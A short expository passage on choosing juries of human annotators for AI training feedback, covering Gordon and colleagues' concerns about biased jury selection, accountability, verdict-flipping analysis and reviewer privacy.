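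An explicit choice of jurors is easier to criticise, but it isn't necessarily fair. Gordon and colleagues point out that a builder could fill a jury with racists, or that a company could blame the jury for a decision the company made itself. They recommend publishing each jury's make-up and letting outsiders try different ones. Their software can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse a verdict, which would help someone argue that the choice of jurors determined the result. The system needs personal information about reviewers, such as their race and politics, and a leak could expose them.

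The developer would choose the jury for training feedback and face little pressure to explain its choice, since users rarely learn that their messages were excluded. It could let representatives of affected groups choose the juries for items about those groups, but the representatives would also disagree, and someone would have to choose them.
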